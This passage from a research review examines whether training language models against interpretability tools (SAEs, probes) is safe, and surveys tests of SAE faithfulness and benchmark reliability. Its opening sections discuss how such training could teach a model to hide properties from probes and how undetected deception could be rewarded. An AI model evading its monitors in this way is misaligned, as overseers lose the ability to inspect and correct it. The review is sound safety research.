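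The best-known warnings apply this argument to any use of interpretability in training. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) quotes two of them. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability techniques "The Most Forbidden Technique". On this view, developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process that produced it or on the tools that reveal that process.

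These warnings rest mainly on reasoning about incentives, but there is also experimental evidence that training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less reliable. It is much less clear how often this happens, and whether tools that weren't used in the training also become less reliable.

### Goodfire's case for guiding training

Tom McGrath, a co-founder of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the opposite case in his February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. McGrath wants them to see what each training example would teach the model and choose which of those lessons it learns.

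His illustration is a text that solves maths problems in the style of a pirate. Training on many such texts would teach the model maths and also teach it to talk like a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire calculates a score for each SAE latent:

$$s_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_{i,t}\,(d_i\cdot g_t)$$

Here $h_{i,t}$ is latent $i$'s value on token $t$, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss at that token's activation, and $T$ is the number of tokens. If a maths latent has a value of 2 on a token and $d_i\cdot g_t$ is −0.3, that token contributes −0.6. A negative score means strengthening the latent would lower the loss, so ordinary training would tend to strengthen it.

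McGrath says the obvious next step, deleting the pirate directions from the gradient, fails because the model learns another way to express the same thing. For example, suppose the strength of the pirate style is the first number in an activation plus a tenth of the second, and fitting the text requires an increase of 1. If the developer blocks changes to the first number, training can raise the second by 10 instead. Goodfire's principle is "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients), which means not pushing against what the model is learning from the data. McGrath says some algorithms can select what a model learns without this problem, and names methods such as gradient routing as inspiration.

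In the LessWrong post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, Satya Benson asked whether Goodfire was managing the risks properly. One commenter replied that selecting parts of the gradient would be safe only if researchers could interpret every part correctly, because otherwise the training pressure would shift to the parts they don't understand. The scores above have this weakness, because an SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly and the remainder has no label. The objection is weaker against methods that leave the model an acceptable way to fit the data, because training then puts less pressure on the model to use the unlabelled part.

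McGrath acknowledges that training on interpretability tools conflicts with using them for testing. He suggests training with tools that need relatively little compute, such as SAEs, and keeping more powerful ones, such as models that answer questions about another model's activations, for the final test. The two sets of tools could fail together if they rest on the same assumptions. He calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before use on a leading model.

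Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome. The company announced this line of research along with a $150 million funding round that valued it at $1.25 billion, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam.

### Features as rewards

Goodfire's most detailed evidence is an experiment on hallucinations, false claims that a model states as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT with reinforcement learning, which has a model try out responses and makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

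Their system uses four probes. One finds the factual claims in a long answer, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false. When that probability is high, the system asks the model to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections. All four learned from labels by a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used web search to check facts. The reward for a response $y$ is a product:

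$$R(y)=\mathrm{legibility}(y)\times\mathrm{relevance}(y)\times p_{\mathrm{frozen}}(y)$$

The original Gemma judges legibility and relevance. The last factor is the probe's estimate that the response deals with the error properly, and the probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the text. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

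where $J$ is the expected reward and $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, writes $y$. Prasad and colleagues use a more elaborate version, but there too the reward depends on the model's text and not directly on its activations. Moving a signal to a different direction inside the model therefore earns nothing unless the text also changes. The model could still learn to write false corrections that fool the probe, a risk that any learned reward has.

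The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 points of this reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims in its first answers. Another 13 came from retractions and corrections that resolved errors, and 35 came from inserting these into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Gemma without this training, but with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. Much of the full system's improvement therefore comes from using probes while the model writes, which critics of training on probes don't object to.

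Prasad and colleagues estimate that probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818 in computing, compared with about $344,000 for using Gemini with web search. The trained model made almost as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4, down from 63.6), so it hadn't simply become more cautious. Its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, except for a 2-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

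The reward probes still worked on the trained model's own activations, which is the most relevant finding for the dispute. When the researchers used the probes to choose the best of 32 responses, success rates were about the same as with the frozen copy's activations. This is encouraging, but it comes from one training run, and using the frozen copy had removed the most direct incentive to evade the probes. The same grading system supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the tests could miss errors that Gemini and the probes share, though the researchers also checked labels by hand.

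Hallucination is also a fairly easy case, because no other part of the reward favoured false claims. In the two-number example, the model becomes honest in this situation. Deception that helps a model earn a high reward would be a harder test. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training might change the result.

### Whether to do the research at all

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doesn't know whether developers should train leading models on interpretability measures, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) argues that some goals may be easier to specify using a model's internals than its behaviour, such as training it not to act well only because it knows someone is watching. He adds that all training optimises some imperfect proxy, and he sees no fundamental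 reason to accept proxies based on behaviour but forbid those based on internals.

Nanda is most optimistic about cases where the training data allows more than one solution. For example, training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave much more widely, although learning only the narrow behaviour would fit the data equally well. An intervention against the wider misbehaviour only has to make the narrow solution easier to learn. He says his work on concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen directions from the activations during training, suggests this works to some extent. The pirate texts are different because every example calls for pirate talk.

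He is more worried about training that regularly updates the probe. If the probe stays fixed during training, a researcher may be able to train a new one on the finished model. If the developer keeps retraining the probe to find the signal again, the model may eventually stop representing the property in any form a probe can detect.

A commenter on the post objects that interpretability is the last independent check. If a developer trains on behaviour, a researcher can still examine the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, and if that is trained on too, the model's activations. Training on the activations as well would leave nothing else to examine. Nanda replies that interpretability includes many techniques, and some may keep working when others fail. He also doubts that it is a dependable test yet, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. His reply is plausible,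 but he leaves open whether other techniques would keep working, so his argument supports experimenting with the method more than using it on a leading model.

They also disagree about what companies would do with the results. The commenter expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone proves that it teaches models to hide things. Nanda thinks changing training systems would be inconvenient enough to prevent casual use. Another commenter estimates that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days at most, which suggests that inconvenience would do little to prevent casual use of methods like Goodfire's.

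Byrnes accepts the warnings for language models but defends research on a different, brain-based design. People can feel bad because they believe a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must turn beliefs into a reward signal. Byrnes argues that this signal changes what people want without directly rewriting the belief that produced it. In a language model, the same weights hold wants and beliefs, so training can alter the representation that the probe reads. Prasad and colleagues' frozen copy separates the two in a limited way. Byrnes later added a correction that applies to both designs. A system that happens to deceive without being detected will still get the reward, so it will deceive that way more often.

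*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a compromise. A company could train a model on interpretability tools if it ran its safety evaluations on the version saved before that training and made that version equally available. The evaluations would then use tools that the model hadn't yet learned to evade. But they couldn't detect new problems introduced by the later training, and most people would probably use the later version.

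## Tests of whether a trained-in explanation is faithful

Both sides of this dispute need a way to tell whether training made a model easier to understand or only improved its score. The best evidence comes from tests that the training didn't reward, although a misleading explanation can pass any single test.

### Outputs and later activations

The quickest test is to insert the SAE into the model and measure the KL divergence between the original and new output distributions. A high divergence means the SAE has dropped something the model uses. But a low divergence doesn't rule out that the model now reaches the same predictions through different computations, as the GPT-2 experiments showed, and it is even weaker evidence of faithfulness if the training loss included the divergence.

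Joint training also calls for a comparison with an ordinary model. Suppose an ordinary model's loss rises from 3.00 to 3.20 nats when an SAE is inserted, while a jointly trained model's loss rises from 3.15 to 3.22. The gap is 0.07 instead of 0.20, but only because the jointly trained model is worse without the SAE. With the SAE inserted, it still predicts text slightly less well than the ordinary model does.

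Comparing activations in later layers can reveal that the output was computed differently, as it did for the KL-only SAEs. The comparison needs a scale, such as the squared error divided by the variance of the activations, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. A low squared error can still hide a small change that matters.

### Agreement between seeds

SAEs other than the KL-only ones are also unstable across seeds. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose, who found that only about 30% of latents were shared between training runs with different seeds.

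Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried to make SAEs trained with different seeds share more latents by penalizing the squared size of their weights. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model with three seeds. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same latent in the other SAE, with cosine similarities above 0.7. The penalty raised the shared proportion of live latents from under 2% to about 35%.

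Much of that rise comes from a smaller dictionary. With 40 active latents per token, the unpenalised SAE had 16,384 live latents and the penalised one had 1,699. The number of shared latents therefore rose from under 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly finds a better dictionary size, but they didn't train an unpenalised SAE with about 1,700 latents to check.

Their steering result needs a similar adjustment. Steering succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without it. However, they steered only latents for which a language model had produced a valid explanation. All 300 sampled latents had one without the penalty, but only 185 did with it. If we count the other 115 as failures, the success rate with the penalty falls to 8.0%.

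The number of seeds limits what a comparison can establish. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) compares methods with a permutation test, which measures how often a random regrouping of the results would give a difference at least as large as the real one. With three runs of each method, there are only 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three. Even if every run of one method beats every run of the other, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. With four runs of each, it can be as low as 2/70, or about 0.03.

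Runs with different seeds can also match for trivial reasons. Every run of the ParityTransformer has the same feature directions, and every run of Steerling would have the same concept names. For such models, researchers have to compare which texts activate each unit and what happens when they edit it. They also have to do this for two complete runs of joint training, because each run produces a different model with its own internal coordinates, so similar features needn't have similar directions.

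### A fresh SAE on the finished model

After joint training, researchers can train new SAEs on the finished model and on an ordinary one, as Lai and Heimersheim did. The new SAEs should vary in design, width and sparsity. If the improvement appears only with the settings used in joint training, the model has probably adapted to that type of SAE.

A single fresh SAE isn't enough, because its settings can determine how many of the features it finds. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that in a synthetic experiment with 128 known features, TopK SAEs recovered 98.4% of the features with 20 active latents but only 23.4% with 50.

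Better reconstruction doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a variant that shares its budget of active latents across a batch, explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features.

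They then gave the features very unequal frequencies, as in real text. All four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%. The SAEs found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones.

Korznikov and colleagues think a more realistic simulation would only be harder. That isn't obvious, because their simulation has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, which is more crowded than the 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions they use on a real model. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that an SAE with good reconstruction has learned the correct features, but we can't use it to estimate what proportion of features real SAEs miss.

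A fresh SAE also can't reveal merged features, for which edits are a better test.

### Edits with effects predicted beforehand

Before editing a latent, researchers write down what the edit should change and what it should leave unchanged. This test detects latents that predict something about the model without causing it.

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for latents linked to wrong answers in two Gemma 3 models, using eight multiple-choice datasets. Classifiers trained on the latents at the end of the prompt partly predicted errors. Given one wrong answer and one right one, they rated the wrong one as more likely to be an error about 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

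The researchers removed latents that mainly tracked surface details, such as the prompt's format or the answer letters, and kept 55 whose decoder directions suggested an influence on the answer. They then switched each one off, set it to its average or strengthened it. Making these changes on the question or the answer options corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for randomly chosen active latents. Across 41,280 such edits, 35 turned a wrong answer into a right one and 36 did the reverse.

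These latents therefore influence the answer more than random ones do, but editing them doesn't reliably repair errors. The experiment changed one latent at a time, so it can't rule out that errors depend on several latents together. Latents chosen by another method, HalluSAE, shifted the model's preference between answers about 11 times as far when edited at the end of the prompt, but 3,650 edits corrected only 5 answers and spoiled 9.

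An edit should also leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the latents' values, $z'$ their edited values and $D$ the decoder matrix, Lamsiyah and colleagues give the edited activation as

$$h' = h + D(z'-z)$$

Suppose the activation is (3, 1) and the SAE reconstructs it as (3, 0) from one latent with a value of 3. Switching off the latent with this formula gives (0, 1). Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction would give (0, 0). A change in the prediction might then come from losing the 1 rather than from switching off the latent.

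Even a successful edit may work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one such case, found by Makelov and colleagues. As a simple example, suppose an activation's first number is +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but later layers ignore it and the model gets the sentiment from somewhere else. The second number is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed.

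Suppose a researcher believes that the direction (1, 1) represents sentiment. They take a negative review's activation, (−1, 0), and give it the positive review's value along that direction. This adds (1, 1) and produces (0, 1). Because the second number is no longer 0, the prediction may change to "positive", as the researcher expected. But the edit moved information from the first number, which the model ignores, into the second, which the model never uses for sentiment. Checking whether the edited activation resembles any that occur naturally can expose the problem.

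Deleting a latent can also make it look unused when the model normally uses it, because the model may have a backup route that keeps the output the same.

### Removing what the explanation leaves out

Explanations often leave part of the model unexplained, such as an SAE's reconstruction error, Steerling-8B's residual or the attention paths around the ParityTransformer's bottlenecks. Removing that part tests how much the model's behaviour depends on it. If performance falls sharply, a list of active latents is an incomplete account of the model, even if every description on the list is correct.

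For one SAE on a frozen model, deleting the SAE's error is the same as the output test, because the reconstruction already leaves out the error. Replacing the activations at every layer at once is a harder test. In a model with a bypass, one can replace the bypass's contents with those from an unrelated text instead of deleting them. This keeps the activations closer to what the later layers normally receive, so a fall in performance is more likely to come from the missing information than from unfamiliar inputs.

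A model that passes a faithfulness test may still have unreadable latents. Closing every bypass pushes training to send the same information through the named units, which could worsen concept leakage.

### Random transformers

Any score should be compared with the score the same procedure gives when there is little to find. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models whose weights had been replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

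In many settings, latents from models with random weights got automated interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. The difference was clearer in the smallest models. Scores fell nearly to the level of guessing only when each token got a new random vector every time it appeared.

That last result suggests an explanation. A random transformer still gives the word "whale" a consistent starting vector, and traces of that vector survive in later layers. An SAE can learn a latent that fires on "whale", and the description "the word whale" then predicts the latent's activity very well, even though the model hasn't learned anything about whales.

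Another measure did separate trained from random models. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activity over different tokens. The entropy is 0 for a latent that fires only on "whale" and ln 8, or about 2.1 nats, for one that fires equally on eight tokens. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it tended to stay low.

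These results show that a high average score isn't enough to prove that SAEs have found something in a trained model, though they don't rule it out. Farnik and colleagues' Jacobian SAEs did better on this control, since their connections were sparser in the trained model than in the random one. For joint training, a useful additional control would be a model trained only on the interpretability loss, not on predicting text. If its latents scored just as well, we could learn little from the scores about what ordinary training had taught the jointly trained model.

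### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues instead left the language model unchanged and made part of the SAE random. They worked mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In one version they froze the decoder at its random starting directions, and in another they froze the encoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions.

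The soft-frozen version almost matched ordinary SAEs. It scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and its best RAVEL score was 0.78, compared with about 0.72 to 0.74. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the standard tests doesn't prove that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

But a soft-frozen SAE can learn a good deal, so this baseline is far from random. If a latent starts at a random direction $r$ and a real feature lies along a perpendicular direction $f$, the latent can move to $0.8r + 0.6f$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

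The fully frozen versions are a fairer comparison, and they did worse. With a JumpReLU design, they explained 58 to 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for the ordinary SAE. On RAVEL, the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62. It matched the ordinary SAE on sparse probing, at 0.70, but that test uses only the latents' values, which come from the encoder, and the encoder was still trained. Freezing the encoder reduced the score to 0.65.

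The tests do detect learning when researchers freeze the part being measured, but the differences are smaller than the raw scores suggest. On sparse probing, where guessing scores 0.50, an SAE with a random encoder achieves three-quarters of the ordinary SAE's lead over guessing. Researchers should therefore report the lead over a frozen version as well as the score.

### Raw neurons

A model's own neurons are another baseline, and they need no extra training. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) ran SAEBench on the neurons in MLPs (feed-forward layers). The table shows their results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. For absorption, lower is better.

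| Units | Automated interpretability | Sparse probing | Absorption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE latents | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.087 |
| Transcoder latents | 0.790 | 0.854 | 0.025 |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 0.000 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.000 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.679 | 0.798 | 0.007 |

The SAE scores 0.010 higher than the ten most active neurons on automated interpretability, which is less than the smallest reliable difference of 0.016 in Chanin's audit. In a blind check of 50 SAE latents and 50 neurons, one of the researchers found that 9 latents and 8 neurons represented a concept, and could make no sense of 35 latents and 36 neurons. One person's ratings are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the automatic scores.

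The random weights scored 0.798 on sparse probing, higher than the ten most active trained neurons. They also had almost no absorption, so a low absorption score doesn't by itself indicate good features. This is another reason to be cautious about the ParityTransformer's near-zero score.

These results don't make neurons an adequate replacement for SAEs. The ten most active neurons accounted for only 16% of the variance in the MLP's output, compared with 70% for the SAE. Each of those ten neurons may be readable on its own, but most of the output comes from the other neurons. An explanation that uses all the neurons accounts for the whole output but is no longer short.

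Ye and colleagues also compared the directions of neurons and transcoder latents. About 66% of transcoder latents had no neuron with a cosine similarity of 0.3 or more, and only 3% had one above 0.9. The researchers can't tell from their data whether the transcoder splits neurons into simpler features or learns features the model doesn't have. In the small sparse transformer with known features, a mismatch was clearly an error, but in an ordinary dense model it may not be, because neurons may not be the right units to compare against.

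### An ordinary model of equal loss

When training changes the model, the comparison also needs two ordinary models, one with the same prediction loss and one trained on the same text. The ParityTransformer comparison included only the model with the same prediction loss.

The SAEs and their code have to match too. Baker and Li compared two kinds of SAE whose losses are mathematically the same. Their results differed clearly until the researchers matched five implementation details, including the decoder's initial scale and the distribution of its starting weights. With two still unmatched, the fraction of variance explained differed by 0.018, while the variation between seeds was about 0.001. If a new method comes with new code, a difference that is highly significant across seeds might come entirely from the code rather than the new loss.

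### How far the benchmarks can be trusted

Even with good controls, SAEBench is poor at comparing similar methods. Chanin calculated 34 measures for the four similar Matryoshka variants in the audit. Only seven showed differences between the variants that were unlikely to be due to chance: four measures of reconstruction, two versions of the newer sparse probing test, and RAVEL's combined score.

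Different measures also disagreed about which SAE was best. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 for very different SAEs and 0.08 for the similar variants, where 1 is perfect agreement. Many changes to an SAE's training loss are similarly small, so a win on one test from one run is almost no evidence that the SAE is better.

SCR and TPP are the least reliable of these tests. On synthetic data, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones. Baker and Li found that the two tests can also contradict each other. They compared two SAEs for the same model. Because having fewer live latents can raise both scores, they limited one SAE to 1,474 live latents, the same number as the other. The SAE with the new design scored higher on SCR (0.10 versus 0.02) but lower on TPP (0.11 versus 0.19).

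Sparse probing is more reliable, though it is better for identifying poor SAEs than for ranking good ones. On the synthetic data, its scores generally rose with the true quality of the dictionary. But when it used 16 latents to detect single features, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, even though the average similarity between their decoder directions and the true ones was only 0.56 to 0.79.

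### An invented example

Suppose a team trains a model with an SAE penalty, and the cross-entropy gap at 40 active latents falls from 0.20 to 0.10 nats. The new model and an ordinary one both have a prediction loss of 3.00 nats. The team then runs the other tests, and the last two columns show two possible sets of results. All the numbers are invented.

| Test | Ordinary model | Clearer model | Better score only |
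| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error in later activations, as a share of variance | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Latents shared between seeds | 30% | 45% | 29% |
| Gap with fresh SAEs of other designs (nats) | 0.19–0.24 | 0.10–0.13 | 0.19–0.23 |
| Predicted edits that worked, out of 100 | 45 | 70 | 46 |
| Loss added by SAEs at every layer (nats) | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Interpretability score above that of a random model | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

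In the last column, the gap is smaller only with the SAE that trained alongside the model. The two have adapted to each other, and nothing else has improved. In the column before it, the gap is also smaller with SAEs that weren't used in training, and people correctly predict the effects of edits more often. With 100 edits per model, chance could easily produce a difference of 1 but would rarely produce one of 25.

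Real results would probably be mixed. If the fresh SAEs do better and the seeds agree, but only 40 of the predicted edits work, the model may have merged two features, such as "legal text" and "formal text". An edit meant to remove legal vocabulary would then also make a formal letter sound casual. If the edits work but inserting SAEs at every layer still adds 1.3 nats to the loss, the latents may be accurate about what they capture, but the model also relies on much that they leave out.

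Even the good results wouldn't prove that the SAE penalty caused them. As with the Shakespeare model, the team would also need to compare the penalty with ordinary regularisation, such as weight decay.

### The main experiments

The table below applies the six tests to the main attempts to train for interpretability. "Trained for" means the training loss rewarded the result directly. "Built in" means the units being explained are already part of the model, so there is no reconstruction to compare. The last column includes only the harder forms of removal, such as inserting SAEs at several layers or closing a path around the sparse units.

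SoLU fails that last test because its performance dropped sharply without the extra normalisation that let small activations through. Steerling fails because removing the residual from a smaller version made that version's predictions much worse. The weight-sparse transformers get a mixed result because some pruned circuits worked differently from the complete model.

The studies also differ in their controls. The SoLU, ParityTransformer and weight-sparse transformer studies compared their models with ordinary models that performed about equally well, while the codebook study compared its codes with neurons.

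| Experiment | Outputs | Later activations | Seeds | Fresh SAE | Predicted edits | Error or bypass removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL-only SAEs | Passed (trained for) | Failed | Failed | Model unchanged | Not reported | Not reported |
| SAEs with the downstream term | Passed (trained for) | Passed (trained for) | Passed | Model unchanged | Passed in one case | Not reported |
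| Short KL fine-tune | Passed (trained for) | Not reported | Not reported | Model unchanged | Mixed | Not reported |
| Low-rank adapters | Passed (trained for) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Passed in the adapted model only | Passed (trained for) |
| SAE regularisation | Passed on most layers | Not reported | Not reported | Passed on most layers | Not reported | Passed |
| SoLU | Built in | Built in | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Failed |
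| Codebook features | Built in | Built in | Not reported | Not reported | Passed | Mixed |
| ParityTransformer | Built in | Built in | Not reported | Not reported | Mixed | Mixed |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Built in | Built in | Not reported | Not reported | Passed for one circuit | Mixed |
| Steerling-8B | Built in | Built in | Not reported | Not reported | Mixed | Failed |
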